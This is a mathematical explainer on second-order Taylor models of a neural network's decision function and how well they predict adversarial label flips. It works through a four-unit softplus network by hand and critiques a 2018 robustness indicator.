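# Second-order Taylor models of a neural network's decision function and adversarial misclassification

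## The decision function, its gradient and its Hessian

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a neural network misclassifies it, although a person sees little or no difference. One way to study how this happens is to replace the network, near one image, with a function simple enough to solve by hand. A second-order Taylor model does this using three quantities measured at the image: how far the correct class is ahead, how steeply that lead changes as the pixels change (the gradient), and how the steepness itself changes (the Hessian). The model predicts which small alterations eliminate the lead and how large they have to be.

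Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported and named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used the L-BFGS optimisation routine to look for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label, and succeeded for every network and sample they tried. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, one small network that had made no training errors misclassified every image after an average distortion of 0.058 per pixel. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused that network no errors. Other networks, some trained on different data, also misclassified many of the altered images.

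Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that linear behaviour is enough to cause adversarial examples when the input has many dimensions, whereas earlier explanations had relied on the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. If a score is a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m, then raising each input by a small amount ε where its weight is positive, and lowering it by ε where its weight is negative, raises the score by ε·m·n. No single input moves by more than ε, but the total grows with n, so in an image with thousands of pixels many invisible changes can add up to a large change in the score. Researchers still dispute whether linearity or curvature causes adversarial examples, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) and *Solving adversarial examples requires solving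 exponential misalignment* (2026) both report that the field has no consensus on the cause.

### Logits, margins and label flips

A classifier with ten classes ends in ten numbers, the logits, one score for each class. Its label is the class with the highest logit. Write z_y for the logit of the correct class and z_j for that of any other class j. The decision function is the lead of the correct class over its best rival:

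F(x) = z_y(x) − max over j ≠ y of z_j(x)

*Interpreting Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) uses this definition. The network's label is right where F is positive and wrong where F is negative, so the surface F = 0 is the decision boundary.

The value of F at the unaltered image is the margin. It is a difference of scores, not a distance in pixel space. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) calls it the "logit margin" and distinguishes it from the "input margin", the length of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. Multiplying all of a network's logits by ten makes the margin ten times larger but does not move the boundary, so the margin is meaningful only relative to the slope of F.

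When a change in the image makes a different class the runner-up, F has a kink, where its gradient and Hessian are not well defined. Most work avoids this by fixing one rival class t and studying only z_y − z_t, as *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Singla and Feizi, 2020) does. F is the smallest of these differences over all rival classes, so it is never greater than z_y − z_t, and it is smaller whenever a third class overtakes t. Considering one rival is therefore enough to show that the label flips, but a proof that it does not flip has to cover every rival.

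The nearest decision boundary may be with a class that scores lower than the runner-up. Suppose class A trails the correct class by 2 and class B trails it by 3, and that moving the input one unit can shrink the lead over A by at most 1 and the lead over B by at most 3. A linear estimate then puts the boundary with A 2 units away and the boundary with B 1 unit away. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) chooses the target class this way, dividing each gap in score by the length of that gap's gradient.

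### The linear model and its flip distance

Let d be the perturbation, a list of changes with one entry per input number, and let g be the gradient of F at x. The linear model is

F(x + d) ≈ F(x) + g·d

where g·d multiplies matching entries and adds the results. How far one must go to bring this to zero depends on how one measures distance. The l2 norm of d is its ordinary Euclidean length. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single entry.

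For a given l2 length r, the steepest way down is straight against the gradient, and F falls by r times the l2 norm of g. For a given l-infinity size ε, the worst perturbation moves every entry by the full ε against the sign of its slope, and F falls by ε times the sum of the absolute slopes, which is the l1 norm of g. Setting the fall equal to the margin gives the two flip distances:

- l2 perturbations: margin ÷ ‖g‖₂
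- l-infinity perturbations: margin ÷ ‖g‖₁

With a margin of 1 and a gradient of (3, 4), the linear model puts the smallest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary at 1/5 in the Euclidean norm and 1/7 in the maximum norm. *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming* (Balda, Behboodi and Mathar, 2018) derives the general rule for any such norm, which is to divide the margin by the dual norm of the gradient, and proposes the average of this ratio over a test set as a measure of robustness. The ratio is an estimate, exact only if F is linear. DeepFool therefore takes the step, computes a new gradient at the new point, and repeats until the label changes.

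A proof in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) shows how much the gradient can vary without preventing the label flip that the linear model predicts. The input moves in the direction −g for twice the linear flip distance. If the gradient along this path never differs from g by more than a third of g's length, F falls by at least four thirds of the margin. F is then at most minus one third of the margin, so the label has flipped.

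Benchmarks set the distances that matter in practice. CIFAR-10, the usual one, consists of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, so each image is a list of 3,072 numbers. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) limits changes to these images to 8/255 in the l-infinity norm, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and to 0.5 in the l2 norm. It took these limits from earlier papers, which chose them to keep the image's true class unchanged. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) still uses the l-infinity limit of 8/255, testing its networks with AutoAttack, the suite of four attacks that RobustBench also runs.

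The l-infinity budget of 8/255 allows much larger changes than the l2 budget of 0.5. If all 3,072 numbers move by 8/255, the l2 length of the change is 8/255 times the square root of 3,072, or about 1.74, three and a half times the l2 budget. The distance needed to flip the decision also depends on how the gradient is spread across its entries. For example, if the margin is 1 and each of the gradient's 3,072 entries has size 0.01, its l1 norm is 30.7 and its l2 norm is 0.55. The linear model then predicts a flip at an l-infinity distance of about 8.3/255, just outside the budget, and at an l2 distance of 1.80, far beyond 0.5. Goodfellow and colleagues described this effect, in which many small changes add up.

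### Attacks that follow the gradient, and training against them

Attackers usually work with the training loss instead of F. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities that sum to one, and the cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), introduced by Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step that moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises this loss. With two classes, the loss gradient points exactly opposite to g, so FGSM takes the linear model's worst l-infinity step. With more classes, the loss gradient is a sum over all the rival classes, weighted by their probabilities, so the two steps can differ. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, FGSM made one network misclassify 89.4% of the images.

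Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind, computes a fresh gradient at each, and pulls the image back whenever it leaves the allowed budget. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it the standard attack. If the gradient were constant throughout the budget, PGD would gain nothing over FGSM, so the gap between the two attacks is a rough sign of how much the loss curves. A clearer sign is that some of the perturbations Mądry and colleagues found pointed against the gradient at the original image, a direction in which a linear model of the loss predicts that the loss will fall.

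Adversarial training means training a network on inputs perturbed to raise its loss. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on clean and FGSM-perturbed images, weighted equally, and cut the error rate under FGSM attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues used PGD to search for the perturbation with the highest loss, and trained the weights to make that loss small. Their CIFAR-10 network was 46% accurate against the strongest attacks they tried.

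### The quadratic model and its remainder

The quadratic model adds one term:

F(x + d) ≈ F(x) + g·d + ½ d·H·d

H, the input Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of F with respect to every pair of inputs. For a CIFAR-10 image it has 3,072 rows and as many columns, over nine million entries. (The common ReLU networks are linear piece by piece and have a Hessian of zero almost everywhere, so what follows assumes a smooth network.)

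Because H is symmetric, it has 3,072 mutually perpendicular eigenvectors, each with an eigenvalue λ. For a perturbation of length r along one eigenvector, the curvature term adds ½λr² to F. An eigenvalue of −4 therefore lowers F by 0.5 at length 0.5 and by 2 at length 1. Any other perturbation can be split into components along the eigenvectors, and their contributions to the curvature term add up. Reversing d changes the sign of the gradient term but leaves the curvature term unchanged, so if the curvature along d is negative, the curvature term lowers F for both d and −d. When d is perpendicular to the gradient, the linear model predicts no change in F and the leading term comes from the Hessian. Balda and colleagues recommend using a higher-order model in this case.

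Along one direction the predicted flip is a matter of school algebra. Let m be the margin, s the rate at which F initially falls, and κ the amount of downward bending, that is, minus the second derivative of F in that direction. The model reaches zero at

r = 2m ÷ (s + √(s² + 2κm))

When κ = 0, the distance to the flip is m/s, as in the linear model. A positive κ shortens this distance and a negative κ lengthens it. If κ is so negative that the quantity under the square root falls below zero, the quadratic model predicts no flip in that direction at any distance.

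What the model leaves out is the remainder. Suppose the Hessian changes between any two points by at most L times the distance between them; L is then a Lipschitz constant of the Hessian. For a perturbation of l2 length r,

|F(x + d) − quadratic model| ≤ L·r³/6

*Stochastic Variance-Reduced Cubic Regularization for Nonconvex Optimization* (2018) credits this bound to a 2006 paper on Newton's method by Yurii Nesterov and Boris Polyak. *Cubic-Regularized Newton for Spectral Constrained Matrix Optimization and its Application to Fairness* (2022) sets out the proof, which integrates twice. At distance t the Hessian is off by at most Lt, so the gradient is off by at most Lt²/2, and F by at most Lt³/6. The bound on F therefore grows with the cube of the distance. For the same L, it is 42 times as large at distance 1.74, the far corner of the 8/255 budget, as at distance 0.5.

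When the absolute value of the quadratic model exceeds L·r³/6, the model is therefore guaranteed to have the same sign as F. Otherwise, the signs may still agree, but this is not guaranteed. The condition is hard to verify because L must hold over the whole neighbourhood and cannot be determined from measurements at a single point.

A function of one variable shows the rule at work. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of Nesterov's work, plots f(x) = cos x + x²/10 with its quadratic model at x = 0.8, where the second derivative is −0.497 and L = 1. Treat f as a decision function with a margin of 0.761 and walk to the right:

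| Distance | Quadratic model | Remainder bound | True value | Verdict of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.420 | 0.021 | 0.436 | certainly positive |
| 1.0 | −0.045 | 0.167 | 0.097 | none |
| 1.5 | −0.634 | 0.563 | −0.137 | certainly negative |

At distance 1.0 the quadratic model has the wrong sign, and the rule correctly gives no verdict. The true flip is at 1.17. The linear model predicts it at 1.36 and the quadratic model at 0.96, so the quadratic estimate is slightly worse here. The quadratic model matches the downward curvature at the starting point exactly but assumes it stays constant, while the true function starts to curve upward after a distance of 0.57.

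### Expanding the loss instead of F

Much of the literature expands the cross-entropy loss instead of F, so its results must be restated in terms of F. With two classes the loss is log(1 + e^(−F)), which equals log 2, about 0.69, exactly where F is zero. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) treat the label as flipped when the loss rises above log 2. With ten classes there is no single threshold, because the loss at F = 0 can be anything from log 2, when the other eight classes have negligible probability, to log 10, about 2.30, when all ten classes tie.

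The signs turn over. F falls towards a flip and the loss rises towards it, so negative curvature of F corresponds to positive curvature of the loss, and either one brings the flip nearer if value and slope stay the same. The sizes do not carry over so simply. Writing p for the probability of the correct class, the chain rule gives, for two classes,

Hessian of the loss = p(1 − p)·g gᵀ − (1 − p)·H

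where g gᵀ is the table of all products of two entries of g. The second term is the Hessian of F with its sign reversed, and it shrinks as the network grows more confident. The first term comes from the softmax alone and is present even where F is perfectly straight. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) works out its counterpart for any number of linear scores: the curvature in a given direction is the variance of the scores' slopes, weighted by the softmax probabilities.

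Suppose F = 2 − r, which reaches zero at r = 2. The linear model of F gives this flip point exactly. The linear model of the loss predicts a flip at r = 4.75, because the loss is already fairly flat at a margin of 2, and the quadratic model of the loss predicts one at r = 2.34. Since F is linear, the curvature of the loss here only compensates for its small initial slope. The loss is much flatter at larger margins. In a ten-class example from Yu and colleagues, in which all nine rivals have equal logits, the loss drops from 2.30 at F = 0 to 0.05 at F = 5 and hardly changes after that, while F keeps rising at a constant rate.

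## A four-unit network worked by hand

A network with two inputs and four hidden units is small enough to solve exactly, which allows a direct comparison between the flip distances of the linear and quadratic models and the true ones. Its hidden units apply softplus, s(z) = ln(1 + e^z), a smooth version of the ReLU. Softplus is close to 0 when z is very negative and close to z when z is very positive, and it switches gradually from one to the other around z = 0. Two of the units receive x₁ and −x₁, and the other two receive 4x₂ and −4x₂. The decision function is

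F = m − [s(x₁) − s(−x₁)] − [s(4x₂) + s(−4x₂) − 2 ln 2]

There are two classes, and the unperturbed input is the origin, x₁ = x₂ = 0. Both brackets are zero there, so the constant m is the margin.

Both brackets simplify. Since 1 + e^z equals e^z times 1 + e^(−z), the difference s(z) − s(−z) is exactly z, and the first pair of units together produce a straight line. For the second pair, (1 + e^z)(1 + e^(−z)) = 4 cosh²(z/2), where cosh u is the average of e^u and e^(−u). Taking logarithms and setting z = 4x₂ gives

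F = m − x₁ − 2 ln cosh(2x₂)

The graph of F looks like a pitched roof with a rounded ridge. The ridge lies above the line x₂ = 0 and descends steadily as x₁ grows. The roof slopes down on either side, gently at first and then at a constant pitch.

The gradient is (−1, −4 tanh(2x₂)), where tanh u is the slope of ln cosh u and lies between −1 and 1. The only nonzero entry of the Hessian is the second derivative in x₂, which is −8/cosh²(2x₂). At the origin, the gradient is (−1, 0) and the Hessian has eigenvalues 0 and −8. The second pair of units produces the magnitude of 8. Softplus has a second derivative of 1/4 at z = 0, and a weight of 4 multiplies this by 4², so each of the two units contributes 4. The first pair of units also curve, but their curvatures cancel.

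### Nearest flips at margin 1

With m = 1, the linear model is 1 − x₁. The nearest point where it changes sign is (1, 0), at distance 1. The true F is also exactly zero there, so the point is on the real decision boundary, but other parts of the boundary are closer.

The quadratic model is 1 − x₁ − 4x₂², and its boundary is the parabola x₁ = 1 − 4x₂², which bends back around the origin on both sides. Writing t for x₂², the squared distance from the origin to a point on the parabola is (1 − 4t)² + t. This is smallest where 8(1 − 4t) = 1, that is, where x₁ = 1/8. The nearest predicted flips are therefore at (0.125, ±0.468), a distance of 0.484. (This shortcut works because the Hessian has a single nonzero entry; the general problem needs the method described under "Searching for the nearest label flip with a quadratic model".)

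The true F at those two points is still about +0.10, so the label has not flipped. The true nearest flip can be found in the same way, by minimizing the distance to the exact boundary x₁ = 1 − 2 ln cosh(2x₂). The minimum occurs where x₁ = x₂/(4 tanh(2x₂)), and solving the two equations numerically gives (0.163, ±0.490), a distance of 0.516. The quadratic estimate is 6% too short, and the linear estimate is 94% too long.

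The linear and quadratic models err in opposite directions because ln cosh(2x₂) is never negative and never exceeds 2x₂². The true F therefore lies between the two models at every point, and the true flip distance lies between their predictions, though this need not hold for other networks.

The ordering is the same under the maximum norm, where the worst perturbation changes both inputs by the same amount ε. The linear model again predicts a flip at ε = 1. The quadratic model predicts one when ε + 4ε² = 1, which gives ε = 0.390, while the true value is 0.405.

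Gradient attacks that start exactly at the origin would miss these nearer flips. The gradient is (−1, 0) everywhere on the line x₂ = 0, so FGSM, PGD and DeepFool all move along that line and reach the boundary only at (1, 0). PGD avoids this if it starts slightly off the line, because the slope in x₂ is then nonzero and each step moves x₂ further from zero. The Hessian shows the x₂ direction even at the origin, where the gradient has no x₂ component.

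### The radius that the remainder bound guarantees

The classification could still flip at a distance shorter than the predicted 0.484. Once L is known, the remainder bound L·r³/6 rules out flips within some radius. Fang, Marumo and Takeda (2026) note in *Parameter-Free Cubic-Regularized Newton Method* that, for functions with three continuous derivatives, L is a Lipschitz constant of the Hessian exactly when the third derivative never exceeds L in size. The smallest valid L is therefore the maximum size of the third derivative.

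Here the third derivative in x₂ is 32 tanh(2x₂)/cosh²(2x₂), which equals 32u(1 − u²) with u = tanh(2x₂). It peaks at u = 1/√3, or x₂ ≈ 0.33, where its value is 64/(3√3), about 12.3.

The next step is to find how low the quadratic model can go at distance r. On a circle of radius r larger than 1/8, it is lowest at x₁ = 1/8, where its value is m − 1/16 − 4r². Subtracting the largest possible remainder gives a floor under the true F:

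F ≥ 0.9375 − 4r² − 2.05r³ (for m = 1)

The right-hand side reaches zero at r ≈ 0.437, so no perturbation shorter than that can flip the label. This guaranteed radius is about 15% smaller than the true distance.

Part of the shortfall arises because the bound applies the third derivative's peak value to the whole path, although the third derivative is zero at the origin. At the quadratic model's lowest point on the circle of radius 0.437, the bound allows a remainder of 0.172, but the actual remainder is 0.070. The bound must also allow for a remainder that lowers F, whereas in this network the remainder always raises it.

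*Sharp Taylor Polynomial Enclosures in One Dimension* (2023) describes this as a general weakness of the classical method, which bounds a derivative over a whole interval and so gives looser polynomial bounds than necessary. The paper instead derives the tightest polynomials above and below a function on a chosen interval. For the curved term 2 ln cosh(2x₂) on [−0.5, 0.5], the tightest such quadratics are 3.47x₂² below and 4x₂² above. The lower quadratic touches the curve at 0 and at both ends of the interval, and it proves that a flip exists within 0.517. The upper quadratic raises the guaranteed flip-free radius to 0.484, which a bound on the Hessian also gives.

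### Margin 8 and the strip of curvature

Raising m to 8 changes neither the gradient nor the Hessian at the origin, but it makes the quadratic model much less accurate. The linear model predicts a flip at a distance of 8. The quadratic model predicts flips at (0.125, ±1.403), a distance of 1.41, but the true F there is 3.64, nearly half its value at the origin. The nearest actual flips are at (0.552, ±2.208), a distance of 2.28.

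| Margin | Guaranteed flip-free radius (remainder bound) | Quadratic model | True distance | Linear model | True F at the quadratic model's flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.098 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.437 | 0.484 | 0.516 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.608 | 0.696 | 0.800 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.831 | 0.992 | 1.303 | 4 | 1.29 |
| 8 | 1.122 | 1.409 | 2.276 | 8 | 3.64 |

At margins up to 1/8, the nearest flip is straight ahead, at (m, 0), for both models and the true function. The boundary's radius of curvature there is 1/8, so a circle around the origin with a smaller radius touches it only at that point. At larger margins, the curvature moves the nearest flips off to the sides.

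The quadratic model is inaccurate at large margins because its second derivative in x₂ is −8 everywhere. The network's second derivative falls to half that size by x₂ = 0.44, and is −0.57 at x₂ = 1 and −0.01 at x₂ = 2. The network's curvature is concentrated in a narrow strip around x₂ = 0, where the second pair of units switch between their flat and sloping parts.

F's slope in x₂ starts at 0 and levels off at −4. The quadratic model's slope reaches −4 at x₂ = 0.5 and −11.2 at the predicted flip, nearly three times as steep as F ever gets. As the margin m grows, the quadratic model's flip distance grows roughly like half the square root of m, while the true distance grows in proportion to m.

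Outside the strip, F is almost exactly m + 2 ln 2 − x₁ − 4|x₂|, which is linear on each side, with a gradient of length √17, or about 4.12. For m = 8, this expression equals 9.39 at the origin, and dividing by the gradient's length gives a distance of 2.277. The true distance is 2.276, so a linear model is very accurate at margin 8 if its slope is taken from outside the strip.

The same concentration of curvature appears in other work that takes second derivatives of smooth units. *Non-Intrusive Hyperreduction by a Physics-Augmented Neural Network with Second-Order Sobolev Training* (2026) compares softplus's second derivative to a sharp Gaussian and describes this shape as a drawback because it limits the second derivatives a network can represent. The paper instead uses a squared softplus, whose second derivative does not approach zero on the positive side.

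*Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) examines the GELU, another smooth version of the ReLU, with an adjustable sharpness β. The GELU's second derivative is large only when the unit's input is within about 1/β of the switching point. The paper describes this derivative as an edge detector and a high-variance estimator of local structure. The Hessian used to predict flips from a given input therefore depends heavily on which units are near their switching points there.

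### Sharper units make the quadratic model worse

Softplus can also have a sharpness parameter, β. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses the form (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βz)), which is ordinary softplus at β = 1 and approaches the ReLU as β grows. If we replace all four units with this version, and 2 ln 2 with (2 ln 2)/β, the margin stays at m and the outer slope stays at −4. The second derivative at the origin becomes −8β, and the strip becomes β times narrower.

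At β = 100 and margin 1, the quadratic model predicts a flip at a distance of 0.050, while the true distance is 0.246. The true distance is already close to its limit, 1/√17, because further sharpening hardly changes F. The quadratic estimate keeps shrinking towards zero as the Hessian grows without bound. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* explains that, in the ReLU limit, the ordinary second derivative does not exist at the switching point, and its generalised version is a Dirac spike, which is zero everywhere except at a single point but has a total area of 1.

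The Hessian at one point is therefore a poor measure of how much F bends over the distance to a flip. A distant flip depends on the total change in slope from the centre line of the strip to its outside, which is 4 at every sharpness.

### Expanding the loss of the same network

Expanding the cross-entropy loss of this network instead of F would give very different distances. With two classes, the label flips where the loss passes ln 2. If p is the probability of the correct class at the origin, the loss there has gradient (1 − p, 0) and a Hessian with diagonal entries p(1 − p) and 8(1 − p).

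At margin 1, p is 0.731, and the quadratic model of the loss predicts a flip at 0.580, which is too far, whereas the quadratic model of F predicted one slightly too near. At margin 8, 1 − p is 0.000335, and because the loss is so flat at large margins, its quadratic model predicts a flip distance of 22.7, ten times the true one. The quadratic model of F understates the distance at this margin by 38%, although both models use exact derivatives at the same point.

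### Adding higher-order terms

An obvious remedy for an inaccurate quadratic model is to keep more terms of the Taylor series. NIST's *Maclaurin Series and Laurent Series*, part of the American standards agency's online handbook of functions, lists the series for ln cos z and states that it holds for |z| < π/2. Setting z = 2i·x₂, where i is the square root of −1, turns the cosine into cosh and gives

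F = m − x₁ − 4x₂² + (8/3)x₂⁴ − (128/45)x₂⁶ + (1088/315)x₂⁸ − …

for |x₂| below π/4, or about 0.785. The table shows what successive terms do at two points with x₁ = 0. The quadratic model is exactly zero at both.

| Terms up to order | F at x₂ = 0.5, margin 1 | F at x₂ = 1.414, margin 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.167 | 10.7 |
| 6 | 0.122 | −12.1 |
| 8 | 0.136 | 43.2 |
| True value | 0.132 | 3.7 |

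The sums settle around the true value at x₂ = 0.5 but swing more and more widely at x₂ = 1.414. Similarly, the predicted flips become more accurate as the order rises at margin 1, but not at margin 8. At margin 1, the true flip on the x₂ axis is at 0.543, and the second-, fourth- and sixth-order polynomials put it at 0.500, 0.563 and 0.537. At margin 8, the true flip is at 2.35. The quadratic model puts it at 1.41, the fourth-order polynomial never reaches zero, and the sixth-order polynomial reaches zero at 1.18, which is further from the true value than the quadratic model's prediction.

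The limit of 0.785 is the radius of convergence, the distance within which adding terms brings the sum closer and closer to the function. The graph of F does not show this distance, because F is smooth for all real inputs. *Ghosts of Softmax* (Sao, 2026) explains that a Taylor series converges out to the nearest point in the complex plane where the function breaks down, and diverges beyond that distance in every direction, including along the real line.

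Softplus breaks down where 1 + e^z = 0, since zero has no logarithm. The nearest such points are z = ±iπ. A unit that receives 4x₂ reaches them at x₂ = ±iπ/4, a distance of π/4 from the origin. Sao's general rule for a single unit is to divide the distance from its input to the nearest breakdown point by the rate at which the input changes along the chosen direction. Sao applies this rule to training steps, which change a network's weights, but the argument concerns any function along a line, so it also holds for changes to the input.

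Sao qualifies the rule by noting that cancellation between units can make the network's radius larger than that of any unit in it. In the first pair, for example, each unit has a weight of 1 and therefore a radius of π in x₁, but their sum is exactly x₁, so its series is exact at every distance.

The divergence is also visible in the derivatives. The second, fourth, sixth and eighth derivatives of F in x₂ at the origin are −8, 64, −2,048 and 139,264. *HOPE* (2023), which computes high-order Taylor polynomials of whole networks, bounds the error using the next derivative, the order of the polynomial and the distance from the expansion point. Each Taylor term is a derivative divided by a factorial and multiplied by a power of the distance. Here the derivatives grow slightly faster than the factorials, so each coefficient is eventually about 1.62 times the size of the previous one. Each new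 term also has an extra factor of x₂², which is 0.25 at x₂ = 0.5 and 2 at x₂ = 1.414. Each term is therefore eventually about 0.4 times the size of the previous one at the first point and about 3.2 times at the second.

Methods that convert networks into polynomials have to avoid this region. *NN2Poly* (2021) expands each unit around an input of zero and relies on inputs staying close to zero. To keep them there, it limits each unit's output to between −1 and 1 and trains the network so that the absolute values of each hidden unit's incoming weights sum to 1, which keeps the unit's input in the same range. The second pair of units in the four-unit network have weights of size 4, and at x₂ = 1.414 their inputs are ±5.7, well outside the range of −π to π where softplus's series around zero converges.

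### A large remainder and a divergent series

The quadratic model can fail even where the Taylor series converges. At margin 1, the nearest true flip has x₂ = 0.490, which is inside the radius of convergence. The quadratic model misplaces it only because the omitted terms are not negligible, and adding terms corrects the error. The function cos x + x²/10, expanded around x = 0.8 in the previous section, is a clearer example because its series converges at every distance, yet its quadratic model has the wrong sign at x = 1.8.

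When the margin exceeds about 2.05, the nearest true flip in the four-unit network lies beyond x₂ = 0.785. The Taylor series around the origin diverges at that flip, so adding more terms will not reliably locate it.

The quadratic model's error can be small even where the Taylor series diverges. If the second pair of units had output weights a hundred times smaller, and the constant 2 ln 2 were reduced by the same factor, the quadratic model's error at x₂ = 1.414 would fall from 3.7 to 0.037. The radius of convergence would still be π/4, because scaling a function does not move its breakdown points.

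The quadratic model worsens gradually, with no sudden failure at the radius of convergence. Along the x₂ axis of the original network, its error is 0.43 at 0.7, 0.63 at 0.785 and 0.97 at 0.9. Sao's experiments with training steps show a similar tolerance. None of the six trained networks lost its accuracy after a single step shorter than a cautious estimate of the radius, and most collapses came at one to ten times that estimate.

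The remainder bound holds both inside and outside the radius of convergence because it uses only the first three derivatives, not the full series. At margin 8, it rules out flips within a distance of 1.12, which is greater than the radius of 0.785. The size of the remainder is therefore the relevant test of whether the quadratic model can predict flips at a given distance. The radius of convergence determines whether a higher-order polynomial around the same point could eventually do better.

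Expanding again at a different point can help where adding terms cannot. *Finite size effects in the correlation structure of stochastic neural networks* (2013) computed the radius of convergence for the sigmoid, which is the derivative of softplus and has singularities at the same complex points. The radius grows as the expansion point moves away from the switch and shrinks towards zero as the unit gets steeper. In the four-unit network, it is 0.785 at the origin and 1.61 at the margin-8 quadratic model's predicted flip, (0.125, 1.403).

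At that point F is 3.64 and its gradient is (−1, −3.97), close to its final value. A new linear model built there predicts that the label will flip 0.89 away, at (0.342, 2.265). The true F at the new point is −0.02, so the label has flipped. The new point is 2.29 from the origin, and the true minimum distance for a flip is 2.28.

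## The 2018 robustness indicator built on the decision surface

Unlike the four-unit network, a trained image classifier has no exact solution against which to check both Taylor models, so researchers usually estimate its robustness by attacking it and counting the images it still classifies correctly. To measure robustness without an attack, Yu and colleagues expanded the decision function F to second order around an image and proposed the sizes of the gradient and the Hessian as an indicator.

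A popular hypothesis held that networks generalise well when training ends in a flat region of the loss, viewed as a function of the weights. Yu and colleagues found no clear link between this kind of flatness and robustness, but they did find a link between flatness and robustness when they plotted F against changes in the input. Their follow-up, *Interpreting and Evaluating Neural Network Robustness* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2019), describes the method, which plots F at points reached by stepping from an image along two directions in pixel space. Around an MNIST digit, the plot for an ordinarily trained network has sharp peaks and steep slopes, while the plot for an adversarially trained network has a plateau that extends to a change of about 0.3 per pixel, the limit used in its training.

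In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) group these plots with projections, which can put distant points in the same place and distort distances. That objection seems too strong for a plot that evaluates F on a plane through the image, but the plane shows only two of an MNIST image's 784 dimensions. Paiton and colleagues searched for up to 50 perpendicular directions per CIFAR-10 image in which the boundary is close. They found that the distance to the boundary grows smoothly and slowly as directions are added, which a single slice cannot show.

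### Why they preferred F to the loss

Cross-entropy loss flattens when the network is confident. In the ten-class example of Yu and colleagues, the loss is log(1 + 9e^(−F)), which falls at a rate of 0.9 per unit of F at F = 0 but only 0.0004 at F = 10. A plot or Taylor expansion of the loss around a confident image therefore looks nearly flat, even if F is so steep that the boundary is very close.

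### From the margin to a bound

The label survives a perturbation d if F changes by less than the margin:

|F(x + d) − F(x)| < F(x)

Yu and colleagues replaced the change in F with the gradient and Hessian terms of the quadratic model, then decomposed H into its eigenvectors. Let λ_k be the k-th eigenvalue and c_k the component of d along its eigenvector. Then d·H·d is the sum of all the λ_k·c_k². Taking absolute values throughout gives an upper bound on the modelled change:

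Σ |g_i|·|d_i| + ½ Σ |λ_k|·c_k²

If this total is below the margin, the quadratic model predicts that the class will not change. Small gradient entries and small eigenvalues keep the total small, so the paper treats them as signs of robustness.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary for the model to keep its label, because with absolute values every change counts as harmful, including curvature that raises F. For the four-unit network at margin 1, under the maximum norm, the condition holds up to 0.390, the distance at which the quadratic model's label flips. Reversing the sign of the curved part gives F = 1 − x₁ + 2 ln cosh(2x₂), which bends upwards. The bound is still 0.390, although the label does not flip until ε = 1.

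The missing remainder is a more serious problem, because without it the bound applies only to the quadratic model, not to the network. For example, the single-ReLU function F = 1 − max(0, 10(x − 0.1)) has zero gradient and zero Hessian at x = 0, so the bound permits a perturbation of any size, yet the label flips just beyond x = 0.2. A valid guarantee would also need a term for the remainder. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) includes such a term, which measures the error of the first-order approximation, in its per-image bounds for non-smooth networks.

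The components c_k can be much larger than a per-pixel budget. If all 784 pixels of an MNIST image change by 0.3 and the perturbation lies entirely along one eigenvector, c_k is 8.4 and its square is about 71.

### The measurements on MNIST

Yu and colleagues computed the gradient and Hessian on 100 MNIST images, for an ordinarily trained ("natural") network and an adversarially trained ("robust") one. The l1 norm of the gradient was about 500 in the natural network and 50 in the robust one. The l1 norm of the Hessian was 1.26 in the natural network and 0.53 in the robust one. Both norms are lower for the robust network, as the indicator predicts.

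The gradient term contributes far more to the bound than the curvature term. At a radius of 0.3 per pixel, the gradient term can reach 0.3 × 500 = 150 in the natural network. If the Hessian's norm is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, the curvature term is at most ½ × 0.3² × 1.26, or about 0.06. For the robust network, the figures are 15 and 0.02. Curvature this small could change the predicted label only if the gradient term had already brought F to within 0.06 of zero.

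That conclusion depends on which norm was used. If 1.26 were instead the sum of the absolute eigenvalues, or the largest column sum, the curvature term could reach 44 in the natural network and 19 in the robust one, where it would exceed the gradient term. Both figures are for the worst case, in which the whole perturbation lines up with the curvature.

### Which function the Hessian belongs to

The measured Hessian is probably not that of F. The networks came from Mądry and colleagues' *mnist challenge* (2017), a public competition to break a robust MNIST classifier. Each has two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer, all with ReLU units, so the Hessian of F is zero almost everywhere and no norm of it could be 1.26. The text of the 2018 paper also describes H as the second derivatives of a function written with the same symbol as the loss.

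The loss of a ReLU network has curvature because the softmax is curved. Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019) derived an exact formula for the Hessian of this loss in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*. The Hessian approaches zero as the predicted probability of one class approaches one, so a small Hessian norm may simply mean that the network is confident.

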